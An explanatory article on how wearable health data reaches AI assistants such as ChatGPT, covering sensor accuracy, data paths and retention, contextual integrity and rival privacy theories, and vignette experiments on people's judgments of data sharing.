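# How People Judge Sharing Wearable Health Data with AI Assistants

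## What a wearable records and how it reaches an AI assistant

Wearable health devices are watches, rings and wristbands that track the wearer's movement and pulse day and night. The makers' software turns those signals into step counts, heart rates, hours of sleep and daily scores. Owners can now share these results with an AI assistant, a general-purpose conversational system built on a language model. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), posted on 23 July, announced such a feature for adults in the United States, first on the web and iPhones. *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the Android version in late November. By OpenAI's count, more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT a health question each week.

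Whether it is appropriate to share wearable data with an AI assistant depends on which readings are shared, who receives them and under what conditions. Researchers who study such judgments often use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a transfer of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of its social context. Much of their evidence concerns related transfers, such as sending wearable data to a fitness app. Judging how far that evidence applies to an assistant requires a fairly exact description of the data and the path they take.

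### From sensor to score

Wearables rely mainly on two sensors. An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, which is enough to detect footsteps and turning over in bed. A photoplethysmograph, or PPG sensor, shines light into the skin and measures the light that returns, which varies with the volume of blood passing underneath. Motion, skin pigmentation and tissue thickness can all disturb the optical signal, as Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025) point out in *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*.

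Step counts come mainly from the accelerometer. Each maker sets its own threshold for what counts as a step, so two devices on the same person can record different counts.

Resting heart rate is the pulse of a body at rest, which many devices measure overnight. Heart-rate variability is how much the gaps between beats vary, in milliseconds. It is usually calculated by squaring the differences between neighbouring gaps, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For gaps of 900, 950 and 910 milliseconds, the differences are 50 and 40, the squares average 2,050, and the variability is about 45 milliseconds. Devices can measure overnight pulse well. Dial, Hollander and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability*, compared five devices with an electrocardiogram over 536 nights of sleep from 13 healthy adults. The two Oura rings differed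 from the electrocardiogram's resting heart rate by less than 2% on average, or about one beat a minute.

Sleep data is less reliable, because the device infers sleep from stillness and pulse, while a sleep laboratory records brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone. Schyvens and colleagues had 62 adults spend a night in a sleep laboratory wearing two to four of six consumer devices. Every device recognised more than 90% of the 30-second periods of sleep but only 29% to 52% of the periods awake, since someone lying still with a book looks much like someone asleep. The Garmin Vivosmart 4 recorded an average of 4 minutes awake during the night, while the laboratory recorded 42. Total sleep time was off by roughly half an hour to an hour, depending on the device.

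Agreement on sleep stages (light, deep and REM sleep) was only fair to moderate. The six devices scored between 0.21 and 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The Apple Watch Series 8 scored highest, but that ranking may not hold. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* summarises a 2023 test on 75 people in which the same watch scored between 0.2 and 0.4. An assistant's comment on a single night's deep sleep may well reflect sensor error.

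Readiness scores are one step further removed from the sensor readings. Oura's *Readiness Contributors* lists nine inputs to a score out of 100, including the night's lowest heart rate, body temperature and the previous day's activity. Several inputs compare the past 14 days with the wearer's longer-term average. Google calculates its readiness score from heart-rate variability, recent sleep and resting heart rate. The companies do not publish their exact formulas, so a score of 70 may not mean the same thing on different devices.

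### What the readings reveal beyond fitness

All of this matters more for privacy because step counts can also yield inferred data, which is information that someone works out from readings without measuring it directly.

The best accuracy figures come from *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025), a study that Apple researchers ran largely on Apple devices. They trained a model on 27 computed quantities, such as steps, resting heart rate, walking speed and overnight wrist temperature, from about 162,000 volunteers. They then tested how well the model could infer a wearer's state of health from a week of readings. They measured this with AUROC, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly picked week of pregnancy, for example, above a randomly picked week without pregnancy. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

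Using only the everyday computed metrics that apps exchange, the model scored 0.864 for pregnancy and 0.749 for respiratory infection. When the researchers added raw pulse recordings, the scores rose to 0.921 and 0.763, respectively. The everyday metrics already provided most of the predictive information.

These figures fall well short of what a diagnosis requires. An AUROC of 0.76 roughly allows a detector to catch 70% of infections while wrongly flagging 30% of healthy weeks. In 1,000 weeks, 10 of which include an infection, that detector would flag 7 sick weeks and 297 healthy ones. The volunteers were also Apple customers who chose to join a health study, and many of the health labels came from their own survey answers. ChatGPT is not such a model, but anyone with the readings and enough labelled examples could train one.

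In the same study, the model accounted for 59% of the variation in sleep duration even though sleep was not among its 27 inputs. It could do this because long stretches without steps and with a slow pulse are mostly sleep. Someone who withholds the sleep category on a permission screen but shares steps and heart rate therefore still reveals much about how long they sleep.

Wearables also record a higher overnight heart rate after people drink more alcohol. In *Real-world effects of alcohol on heart rate, sleep, and physical activity*, Grosicki, Robinson and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million days of data from 20,968 people who logged their drinking. They compared days when people had one drink more than their own average with days when they had one drink less. Resting heart rate on the night after the heavier drinking was 2.8 beats a minute higher in women and 2.4 higher in men. *The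 Impact of Alcohol on Sleep Physiology*, a smaller smartwatch study, found a rise of about 3 beats after low-to-moderate drinking. Several of Grosicki and Robinson's team work for WHOOP, which makes a fitness band.

That is more than the typical error of a good ring, but it is an average effect, not a detection rate. In women it was about 0.6 of a standard deviation, so the heavier and lighter nights overlap a good deal. Late meals, caffeine and evening exercise can also raise the overnight pulse, as Oura tells its customers. One high reading therefore proves little, though a rise every Friday and Saturday for six months would be more suggestive.

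### Fourteen nights of sleep, from ring to answer

Suppose a woman wears an Oura ring, owns an iPhone and wants to ask ChatGPT why she has been tired for two weeks. The ring records her sleep and sends the readings to the Oura app over Bluetooth, and the app sends them to Oura's cloud, as Oura's white paper *Data Protection & Trust at Oura* (2026) describes. Mozilla Foundation's *Oura Ring Privacy Review* found no way to use the ring without this upload. Oura encrypts the data in transit and in storage, but not end to end, so she has to trust the company's internal controls on who can see it.

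If she has switched on sharing, the Oura app also writes to Apple Health, a store on the phone that other apps can read with her permission. Oura's *Apple Health Integration* lists the data it exports, including when each sleep began and ended, its duration and stages, and heart rate at one-minute intervals. The list does not include the readiness score or heart-rate variability. ChatGPT may therefore lack the readiness score she looks at every morning but still receive her heart rate for each minute of sleep. If she shares heart rate as well as sleep, that comes to 6,720 readings over the fortnight, at eight hours a night.

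Apple Health keeps its records on the phone and can sync them through iCloud. Apple cannot read the synced copy if the user has two-factor authentication and a device passcode, according to Apple's *Health Privacy Overview* (2023). The Android equivalent is Health Connect, which Google's *Learn about Health Connect* describes as a database on the device that Google does not copy to its cloud.

Next, the ChatGPT app asks for access. On an iPhone, she grants it separately for each type of data, but permission to read a type covers data from every source, as Apple's *Protecting access to user's health data* explains. If she approves sleep, ChatGPT can also read sleep records still stored from an old watch or a forgotten sleep app. Once she agrees, a copy of the data goes to OpenAI, and the protections of the health data store on her phone don't cover that copy.

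When she asks her question, ChatGPT draws on the connected data it treats as relevant and might answer that she averaged six hours of sleep and went to bed later each weekend. Those figures are now also in her conversation history. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, disconnecting Apple Health removes the synced data but leaves the chats.

| Where the 14 nights are | Who holds the copy | What removes it |
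|---|---|---|
| Ring and Oura app | The wearer | For the ring, a factory reset |
| Oura's cloud | Oura, on a cloud provider's servers | A deletion request; Mozilla Foundation saw support replies that suggested two to three weeks |
| Apple Health | The wearer, on her phone; Apple too if she uses iCloud | Deletion by the wearer |
| Data synced to ChatGPT | OpenAI, and possibly vendors working for it | Disconnecting the source; OpenAI then deletes the data within 30 days |
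| The conversation | OpenAI, and possibly vendors working for it | Deleting the conversation; any memory ChatGPT drew from it needs its own deletion |

### Three routes into the assistant

The woman could have shared her data without a connection, by typing that she had slept about six hours a night for two weeks or by uploading a screenshot. She would then choose what to share each time, but she could still carelessly upload a full export file, which may hold years of readings.

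A connector is a link that the user switches on once to let the assistant read data held by another service. *AskWearables* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes the basic version, in which the connector exports the record and the language model reads it as part of its input. In the paper's example, a user asks about last night's sleep, and the model also receives six weeks of heart rate, workout and body weight data.

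With tools, the assistant fetches data itself. It sends requests to a server, often one using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking assistants to other software, and can receive any data its access credential allows. A well-chosen request might return 14 numbers, but the basic design doesn't prevent the assistant from requesting far more than it needs. Within the credential's limits, what the assistant sees therefore depends on what it chooses to request.

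Kodathala and colleagues, who propose a gatekeeper between the data and the assistant, distinguish two risks. *Exposure* is the amount of a person's data that enters the assistant's input, regardless of what the assistant writes. *Leakage* occurs when personal data appears in the output where it does not belong. An assistant can receive a lot of personal data and reveal none of it in its answer, and the user would see no sign of the exposure.

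Real products combine these routes. Health in ChatGPT syncs a record in advance, as a connector does, then retrieves parts of it when they seem relevant to a question. The user can request this by adding "@Health" to a message, but if her settings allow it, ChatGPT may also use the data without being asked, for example in a conversation about where to eat.

### The same transfer in five parameters

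Contextual integrity describes any such transfer, or *information flow*, using five parameters. The *sender* is the person or organisation that passes the information on, here the woman, through her phone. The *recipient* is whoever receives it, here OpenAI, though she may think of it as ChatGPT. The *subject* is the person the information describes, here also the woman. The *information type* is the kind of information sent, here 14 nights of sleep times and stages. The *transmission principle* is the condition under which it is sent, here her consent to its use for answering her question.

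The earlier steps are separate data flows. When the Oura app uploads data from the same nights, the recipient is Oura and the condition is the company's terms of service.

If the woman sent the same 14 nights of data to her manager instead, only the recipient would change. She would still be the sender and the subject, and she would consent to the manager using the data for the same purpose, to work out why she is tired. But this would be a different flow, and people may judge it quite differently. A manager can act on a run of short nights when assigning shifts or deciding promotions.

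The example is plausible because Oura sells an Enterprise Platform on which business customers, including those running occupational health programmes, can view the data of members who have opted in. Members can withdraw their consent at any time. The data then come from Oura's servers rather than the woman's phone, so both the sender and the recipient change.

### Reading, reuse and passing on

Deciding whether to share wearable data with an assistant involves three questions. One is whether the assistant may read the data to answer the user. In this case, the data goes from the woman to OpenAI, on the condition she had in mind when she asked.

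Another question is whether the company may reuse the data, for instance to train later models. OpenAI already has the data, so reuse changes the conditions of sharing but not the recipient. Researchers call this *secondary use*, meaning use for a purpose other than the service for which the person provided the data. Different rules can apply within a single chat. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* of November 2026, the company does not train its foundation models on the synced records, but it may use conversations that refer to them to improve its models, depending on the user's settings.

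Another question is whether the assistant may pass the data on. In OpenAI's example, a user has ChatGPT send a running partner a training plan based on her Apple Health data. ChatGPT is now the sender, and the partner, as recipient, may learn from the plan that she has been sleeping badly or has barely run since August. She could reasonably want to share the plan but not those details. Researchers would not learn this by asking only whether she is comfortable sharing health data with AI.

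## Theories of when sharing personal information is appropriate

A woman might be happy for her running partner to see her training plan but not the nights she slept badly. A general wish for secrecy or for control over her data doesn't explain why she draws the line there. Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches at Cornell Tech, developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain such lines. Other theories explain them differently, and researchers can test some of the differences.

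### Nissenbaum's case against secrecy and control

The theory grew out of a puzzle about surveillance in public places. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that the leading accounts of privacy gave poor answers about closed-circuit television and shopper cards. If privacy protects only what people hide, someone walking down a street has no privacy to lose. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) uses the example of a shopping cart to show that ten people glancing into it on ten occasions differs, for privacy, from one party recording and storing its contents, even though the groceries are in plain view every time.

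Defining privacy as secrecy also misdescribes ordinary life. It implies that tenants who tell building owners about their finances, and taxpayers who report their earnings, give up some privacy in return for something useful. Nissenbaum argues that they give up none, because the information goes where it should.

The theory that people should control information about themselves is more plausible. Diamantis observes in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that American state privacy laws still rest mostly on notice and choice. But Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, objects that this model assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Under the model, a company also respects privacy as long as it gives notice and obtains consent, whatever it then does with the data. And sometimes the subject's wishes shouldn't decide whether information is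 shared. For example, doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials even if the patient objects.

In her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum describes the right to privacy as a right to have one's expectations about the flow of personal information mostly met. Consent is one of many transmission principles in her theory, alongside confidentiality, need and reciprocity.

Those expectations come from social contexts such as health care, education and friendship. Each context has its own roles, activities and purposes, and over time people settle on norms for who may tell what to whom. Some norms are laws or professional oaths, and others are unwritten habits, such as not asking colleagues what they earn. The norms matter because they serve the purposes of the context. For example, patients who fear that their doctor's notes will reach an employer may lie to the doctor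 or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's.

Nissenbaum treats a new practice that breaks an established norm as a *prima facie* violation, meaning a violation until someone shows otherwise. She concedes that this makes her theory conservative, so she allows the new practice to be defended. The evaluator compares the old and new practices by whose interests they serve, how they affect values such as fairness and autonomy, and how well they promote the purposes of the context. Disease reporting breaks patient confidentiality but is justified because containing disease is one of the purposes of health care.

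The theory also applies to inferences drawn from wearable data. Nissenbaum imagines a medical insurer that acquires a fitness-tracking company's data and predicts people's heart conditions from their step counts and weight. The insurer might argue that the loose terms on which people shared their step counts also cover the predictions. She rejects this argument because different norms govern information about heart disease. She also thinks the sensitivity of an inference can justify tighter limits on the raw readings. By that reasoning, step counts that can help someone infer a pregnancy may deserve more protection than step counts usually get.

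A recipient can also reuse information without passing it to anyone else. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add the *use* of information as a further parameter, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. Researchers can instead write the use into the transmission principle ("only to answer my question"), but if they do neither, their scenarios won't cover secondary use.

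### Nine steps, applied to fitness trackers

The 2010 book also contains a nine-step procedure for judging a new practice. The first five steps are for describing the practice, and the last four are for evaluating it. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) turns the procedure into guidance for interview studies and works through one case, Fitbit data entering health care. The case uses interviews with 54 people, 21 interviewed in 2013 and 33 in 2017.

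1. **Describe the practice as a flow of information.** A Fitbit records steps, heart rate and sleep and uploads them to the company's servers, from which they can reach other parties.
2. **Find the social context.** Kumar and colleagues take a context to be a domain of life, such as health care, and not a platform or a building. Interviewees said that doctors use such information to treat people, while insurers use it to process claims and set rates. Providing care and paying for it can pull in different directions.
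3. **Name the subject, sender and recipient.** The wearer is usually both subject and sender, though two interviewees pointed out that someone could put the device on a dog or lend it to a child. The recipients here are doctors and insurers.
4. **Identify the transmission principles.** The researchers collected every remark that amounted to "this is fine if" and grouped the conditions. They found eleven, including need, consent, secrecy, getting something in return, and sharing a summary instead of the detail.
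5. **State the existing norm and what has changed.** Patients choose to tell doctors about their sleep and exercise when the doctor needs to know. The tracker makes this information continuous and far more detailed, brings in a company as intermediary, and can send everything automatically.
6. **Judge provisionally whether the practice breaks the norm.** Automatic sending may well do so. One interviewee wore a Fitbit during a hurricane, and it mistook the pressure changes for dozens of flights of stairs. A patient can explain that in conversation but not in an automatic feed.
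7. **Consider the moral and political effects.** Discounts for sharing data can put pressure on people to share, and insurers gain knowledge that their customers lack. Wealthier policyholders tend to get the discounts while poorer ones pay more.
8. **Weigh those effects against the purposes of the context.** Tracking that makes insurance dearer for people who need treatment works against care. Fitbit's warning of a possible irregular heartbeat fits better, because it goes to the wearer, who decides whether to contact a doctor.
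9. **Make a recommendation.** Kumar and colleagues conclude that tracker data should not flow automatically to insurers, and that patients should decide whether to bring it to their doctors.

The interviews support less of this argument than they might seem to. Steps 7 and 8 rely heavily on published work about insurance pricing and on Fitbit's own statements, and Kumar and colleagues present the case as a demonstration, not an empirical finding. The recommendation also depends on a contested value. Someone who ranked early detection above the patient's right to decide could follow the same nine steps and favour an automatic feed to the doctor.

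Part of what Step 6 identifies also applies to assistants. A woman who asks ChatGPT about her tiredness can explain that her baby was ill on Tuesday and Wednesday. Because she is in a conversation, she is closer in that respect to the old norm than a patient whose tracker reports to an insurer. She loses that advantage when the assistant uses her sleep data without her asking.

### Three rival theories

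Some remarks in the same interviews fit other theories just as well. One person, who wanted the decision to stay with them, said, "If I chose to share it with my doctor, that's okay." This fits the view of privacy as individual control. The legal philosopher Charles Fried defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves", which Shmatikov quotes in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*.

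The best argument for control is that people differ in what they want to keep private. One person jokes about insomnia at work while another hides it from a spouse, and no social norm can establish which of them is right. Relying on shared expectations may also impose the majority's preferences on everyone else. Nissenbaum objects that nobody understands what they agree to, but a defender of control can reply that the fault lies with bad consent screens. A screen that offered to send 14 nights of sleep times to answer one question, and then delete them, would be easy to understand. On this theory, the woman will find the connection appropriate if she understands it, can freely refuse it and can undo it later, whoever receives the data.

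The *privacy calculus*, a theory widely used in information-systems research, holds that people decide whether to disclose information by weighing the benefits against the risks. In its simplest form, a person shares when the expected benefit exceeds the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. The theory explains changes of mind well. For example, a woman might ignore the button that connects her wearable to an AI assistant for months, then press it after two weeks of bad sleep, although no norm has changed. The theory also works for new products, because it doesn't require people to agree about what is appropriate. It predicts that people will connect their data if they expect useful answers and think harm is unlikely, and that more people will do so if the answers improve.

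Kumar and colleagues' interviews offer some support for the privacy calculus. One person would have given an insurer the data for something like a $250 gift card, with no health purpose in mind. Another person's view is harder for the theory to explain. They expected to gain personally from sharing with insurers but opposed it because others would "get penalized". The theory could count concern for others as a drawback, but if it counts every moral objection that way, it can't be tested.

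Sandra Petronio's *communication privacy management* theory holds that people regard private information as their own, and that someone they confide in becomes a co-owner with duties. The two then work out rules, openly or tacitly, about who else may know and how much. One of the Fitbit interviewees, for example, said, "I guess if it were my doctor and only my doctor." When a co-owner breaks a rule, or the rule was never clear, the result is what Petronio calls turbulence, and people tighten their rules or stop confiding. The theory's strength is that it explains what happens to information after the first disclosure and covers private understandings between two people that no wider social norm would predict.

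Petronio's theory predicts that the woman sharing the 14 nights of sleep data will want to know who else can see it and will try to set terms, but it is less clear that she can. A friend who promises to keep a secret takes on an obligation, but an assistant's promise doesn't change how long the company keeps the conversation.

All of these theories can explain why someone connects sleep data to ChatGPT, so one person's decision is poor evidence for any of them. Researchers learn more by changing one feature of the request for data and keeping the rest the same.

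| Change to the request | Control | Privacy calculus | Communication privacy management | Contextual integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager receives the data instead of OpenAI, with equally free and informed consent | Still appropriate | Fewer people share if they fear consequences at work | Depends on the rules she and the manager agree | Less appropriate, because the norms of work differ |
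| She gets $250 for connecting | No change while she can refuse | More people share | Little change unless the rules change | More may share, but the flow is no more appropriate |
| She says "tell nobody" before the assistant sends her sleep details to her running partner | Wrong either way, as she never agreed | Less sharing in future, with or without the request | Much worse than if she had set no rule | Wrong either way, if friends don't normally learn this from a third party |

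The change of manager is the strongest test of the control theory. The payment can distinguish the privacy calculus from contextual integrity, but only if researchers ask both whether people would connect their wearable to the assistant and whether doing so would be appropriate. If payment led more people to connect but didn't change the appropriateness ratings, both theories could be right, with the privacy calculus explaining behaviour and contextual integrity explaining judgment.

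Contextual integrity has a weakness too, because researchers can choose from so many transmission principles that they can fit the theory to almost any result afterwards. Kumar and colleagues list eleven, including consent, exchange and secrecy, and Nissenbaum thinks the full list is probably infinite. The theory makes a real prediction only when the researcher states the norm before collecting the answers.

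### Which context an assistant belongs to

The norm for sharing data with a general assistant is hard to state because ChatGPT, for example, may act as a coach, secretary and search engine in one afternoon. When a user asks about her tiredness, her sleep record should stay confidential if ChatGPT resembles a doctor, but she might expect the company to log her question and learn from it if ChatGPT resembles a search engine.

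Nissenbaum faced a version of this problem in her 2010 book, when she judged how web search companies track people's queries. She compared search engines with libraries, whose professional code protects readers' borrowing records, and concluded that search companies owed their users similar confidentiality. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, calls this comparison invalid. If norms are legitimate because they developed within a particular context and serve its purposes, applying them to another context removes the reason to trust them. The choice of libraries is also arbitrary, because newspapers and television are public sources of information too, and their norms of openness would have permitted the tracking.

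Norms conflict even within one context. American librarians promised confidentiality, while the USA Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, allowed the government to obtain library records. An evaluator has to decide which is the prevailing norm.

Diamantis predicts that companies would benefit from this looseness if judges applied contextual integrity. Each side would propose the analogy that suited it, and over many cases the richer and more experienced side would win more often. The maker of an AI assistant could plausibly compare it to a search engine, while the user compared it to a doctor.

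If a context is a domain of life, as Kumar and colleagues define it, an AI assistant isn't a context and has no norms of its own. Instead, the purpose of each flow of information determines which norms apply. Asking about tiredness belongs to health, moving a meeting after a bad night's sleep belongs to work, and sending a plan to a running partner belongs to friendship. This seems right for single requests, but it works less well for a stored record that the assistant can draw on in any conversation, including one about where to eat. Kumar and colleagues leave open how to handle practices that span overlapping contexts.

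*The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) covers the June 2026 meeting of an annual symposium on contextual integrity. It summarises a talk by the computer scientist Noah Apthorpe on what he calls *context gaming*. A company can use design and other cues to shape users' expectations until a questionable flow of information looks normal. For example, an assistant that adopted a doctor's manner might lead people to share what they would tell a doctor, while the company still handled the data under the terms of a consumer app.

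Apthorpe's remedy is to add a separate test, data minimisation, under which the data must be necessary for the stated purpose. Answering the woman's question about tiredness may require her sleep times for 14 nights, but probably not several years of workouts, however natural it feels to share them. Companies can get round this test too, by defining the purpose so broadly that all data counts as necessary. But getting round both tests at once is harder than getting round either one.

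### Recipient, tool or sender

Contextual integrity also requires a sender and a recipient, and an AI assistant isn't clearly either one. Nissenbaum's actors are people and organisations acting in roles. Kumar and colleagues think it logical to count technologies as actors too, but they note that this question is still unsettled within the theory.

According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's summary of the opening discussion at PrivaCI, where Nissenbaum was a panellist, participants worried that the word "agent" can hide who is acting, whose interests the system serves and where the data goes. A user may feel that the system is her own helper and overlook the company that runs it.

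It is probably best to judge a program's role separately for each flow of information. A program that analyses a woman's sleep data entirely on her phone is a tool, like a calculator, and nobody else receives the data. When ChatGPT reads the same data, OpenAI receives it. When ChatGPT writes to her running partner, it selects what to include, so it acts as a sender, though responsibility for the message still lies with some combination of the user and the company.

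The wording of a survey question may affect which information flow respondents imagine. Someone rating "telling ChatGPT about my sleep" may picture a private tool, while someone rating "sending my sleep data to OpenAI" may picture a company. If their answers differ, it may be because they imagined different flows, even if they hold the same values.

### Norms for a new practice

Prégent objects more broadly that some technologies disrupt the norms and values that evaluators would use to judge them. While new norms are still forming, evaluators using contextual integrity have no firm standard to apply, and Prégent concludes that they can assess such technologies only in retrospect. An evaluator who borrows a permissive norm from elsewhere may also find no violation in step 6 and stop before reaching the moral questions in steps 7 and 8.

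Nissenbaum had already partly replied in 2019. She accepted that many new practices have no sensible predecessor, but said that an evaluator can still map the flow and assess interests, values and purposes directly. The current version of the procedure, in Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, makes this explicit. A flow can conform to existing norms, breach one, or reveal a *lacuna*, meaning that no norm covers it. A lacuna now requires a full moral evaluation, just as a breach does.

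This largely removes the danger of stopping too early, as long as evaluators admit the gaps they find. It doesn't help when people dispute the values themselves. The sociologist James Rule, whose argument Prégent takes up, doubts that reasonable people would agree even on the values of American health care, where one observer sees the relief of suffering and another sees a market that prizes speed and efficiency.

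Still, the objection seems weaker for sleep data than for technology in general. Assistants have changed whom people ask about their tiredness, but there is little sign that they have changed what people want from health advice, which is to get better without being harmed for asking. Prégent also doesn't specify how disruptive a technology must be before the theory no longer applies. An evaluator can reasonably treat the assistant's reading of 14 nights of sleep data as a lacuna in existing norms and ask whether it helps people get better without harming them. Sharing the same data with an employer or insurer is a more familiar kind of flow, and older norms cover much of it.

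### Norms and opinions

Researchers who use contextual integrity to analyse data, and not only to frame a question, mostly run surveys in which people rate scenarios. The average rating of a scenario may reflect individual opinions rather than a norm, which is a shared expectation. Nissenbaum notes that people commonly respond to a breach of a norm with surprise, shame, anger or even punishment.

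Suppose 100 people rate, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it is for an assistant to keep their sleep data after answering a question. The average is 3 if everyone chooses 3, but also if 50 people choose 1 and 50 choose 5. Neither result amounts to a norm, and the average doesn't show whether people are indifferent or sharply divided, so researchers need to report the spread of answers. It would also help to ask people how they think others would answer, since someone who recognises a norm should be able to predict what most people will say.

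Kumar and colleagues partly defend the surveys. They argue that in a well-designed survey, individual differences should average out and reveal the population's norms. They make an exception for scenarios too new to have established norms, and some uses of assistants are that new. Ece Gumusel and Sanfilippo presented a survey at PrivaCI that gave 500 people 96 scenarios about language models. They found that judgments of appropriateness influenced people's privacy evaluations most, but that those evaluations varied considerably from person to person.

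People may also accept data sharing because they have no alternative. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 American high school students who were mostly comfortable with the data their school software collects. But the students had to use the software, so their comfort may have been compliance. Brad Stenger and Yuanyuan Feng raised a similar doubt about seven college athletes, whose trust in their coaches may have led them to excuse tracking they would otherwise have resented. Samples this small can show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Resignation doesn't always increase approval, though. In a survey of 598 people by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi, those who felt more resigned about their data rated flows of AI-generated inferences and predictions as less appropriate.

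One questioner at the symposium asked about norms that people are still negotiating, and participants found it hard to say whether the theory describes or prescribes norms in such cases. The nine steps suggest a way to separate the two. Ratings are evidence for step 5, where the researcher establishes what people expect, but they can't settle steps 7 to 9. Even if nine out of ten people approved of insurers reading their sleep data, the interviewee who stood to gain from it but objected on behalf of those who would pay more would still have a point.

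## Experiments on sharing wearable data

Researchers often use vignette experiments, in which people rate how appropriate short scenarios are as the details vary systematically. The method suits contextual integrity because a scenario can specify any of the theory's five parameters. Most of the experiments on wearable data predate assistants that connect to it and concern apps, doctors, relatives and employers.

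### One change at a time

Answers to a survey question such as "Would you share your weight with a fitness app?" are hard to interpret, because someone who refuses may be thinking of advertisers, hackers or an insurer. Researchers can instead ask people to rate two scenarios that differ only in purpose, such as a user sharing her weight for research and the same user sharing it for advertising. If the same people rate the research scenario 1.6 points higher, the researchers can attribute the difference to the purpose.

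In a full factorial design, the researcher writes a scenario for every combination of details. The researcher can then make the same comparison for each type of data and each sender, and see whether purpose matters more for some data than for others. Each person sees the scenarios in a different random order, so boredom or one alarming early scenario doesn't distort answers to the same combination every time.

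Each detail that an experiment varies multiplies the number of possible questions. *Risk Perceptions for Wearable Devices* (2015) combined 72 types of data with 4 recipients for a fictional wearable, which made 288 possible questions about how upset people would be if an app shared the data without asking. Few people would answer that many carefully. Researchers can show each person a sample of the questions or vary fewer details, but an experiment can't measure the effects of details it holds fixed, and respondents fill any gaps in a scenario with their own assumptions.

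### Eighteen scenarios in Flanders

Bourgeus, Vandercruysse and Verhulst (2024), in *Understanding contextual expectations for sharing wearables' data*, used only 18 scenarios. They recruited 500 adults in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, through a commercial panel. The sample was representative in age and gender. Each participant rated every scenario from 1 (very inappropriate) to 7 (very appropriate), with 4 meaning neither.

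The information was the user's location, weight or risk of heart disease. Either the user decided to share it or the device shared it automatically. The purpose was targeted advertising, developing new functions or scientific research, all secondary uses. The average ratings were as follows.

| Information and sender | Advertising | New functions | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, sent by the device | 2.77 | 3.58 | 3.93 |
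| Location, sent by the user | 3.05 | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| Weight, sent by the device | 2.84 | 3.90 | 4.34 |
| Weight, sent by the user | 3.03 | 4.27 | 4.66 |
| Heart-disease risk, sent by the device | 3.10 | 4.29 | 4.73 |
| Heart-disease risk, sent by the user | 3.28 | 4.55 | 4.93 |

The purpose of sharing affected ratings most. Averaged over the other details, research scored 4.47, new functions 4.09 and advertising 3.01. Even the best-rated scenario, at 4.93, fell just short of "mostly appropriate".

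Whether the user or the device sent the data changed ratings by only 0.27 points on average. Scenarios in which users themselves decided to share data for advertising averaged between 3.03 and 3.28, lower than every research scenario in which the device shared data by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the control theory of privacy, under which a user's own decision to share should make the sharing acceptable. The sender's true effect may be even smaller because, as Bourgeus and colleagues acknowledge, the words "you decide to share" may have made the sharing sound justified.

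They also report that the sender made no significant difference when weight or heart-disease risk went to advertising, and suggest that people dislike targeted advertising too much for control to help. The figures hardly support this explanation, because for heart-disease risk, letting the user decide added nearly as much for advertising (0.18 points) as for research (0.20), and the interaction between sender and purpose was not significant in the regression.

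The question asked how *comfortable* respondents were, but the answer options were about how *appropriate* the sharing was. Someone can be comfortable with a practice that they think breaks a norm, so the ratings probably mix personal preference with judgments about what is appropriate.

### From coefficients to odds

The difference between 3 and 4 on a rating scale may not equal the difference between 6 and 7. Bourgeus and colleagues therefore analysed the ratings with a cumulative link mixed model, which treats them as ordered categories. It estimates how each detail of a scenario changes a person's chance of choosing a rating above any given point.

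The meaning of the model's coefficients depends on its link, the function that connects them to probabilities. With a *logit* link, raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change. The paper does not specify its link, but logit is the default for this kind of model in the statistical software R, according to Debian's help file *clmm.Rd*. The standard errors of about 0.12 also fit a logit model, since with 500 raters a probit model, the main alternative, would give roughly half that.

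On that reading, the odds of a higher rating were about 14 times as great for research as for advertising (coefficient 2.63), and about 6 times as great for new functions as for advertising (1.83). The odds were about 1.35 times as great when the user sent the data as when the device did (0.30).

Multiplying the odds by 14 raises the probability by a smaller factor. For example, someone with a 10% chance of rating an advertising scenario at least "mostly appropriate" has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 14 gives 14 to 9, or a chance of about 61%. If the purpose stayed the same but the user, rather than the device, sent the data, the chance would rise only from 10% to about 13%.

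The odds ratios for purpose apply to heart-disease risk sent by the device, which is the model's baseline. Purpose made less difference for location, where research had only about 6 times the odds of advertising and new functions had less than 4 times.

### How much depends on the person

The model also estimates how accepting each respondent was across all the scenarios. This tendency had a standard deviation of 1.87, on the same scale as the coefficients. A person one standard deviation more accepting than average therefore had about 6.5 times the average person's odds of giving a higher rating, a far bigger difference than the sender made.

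That person and someone one standard deviation less accepting than average are 3.75 apart, which is more than the 2.63 between research and advertising. The more accepting person would therefore tend to rate the use of their heart-disease risk for advertising higher than the less accepting person would rate the use of theirs for research.

A short questionnaire on privacy attitudes gave similar results. It classed 24% of respondents as privacy "fundamentalists", 66% as "pragmatists" and 10% as "unconcerned". The unconcerned group's ratings averaged 1.2 points higher than the fundamentalists', a difference more than four times as large as the effect of the sender. Whether respondents had used a wearable made no significant difference.

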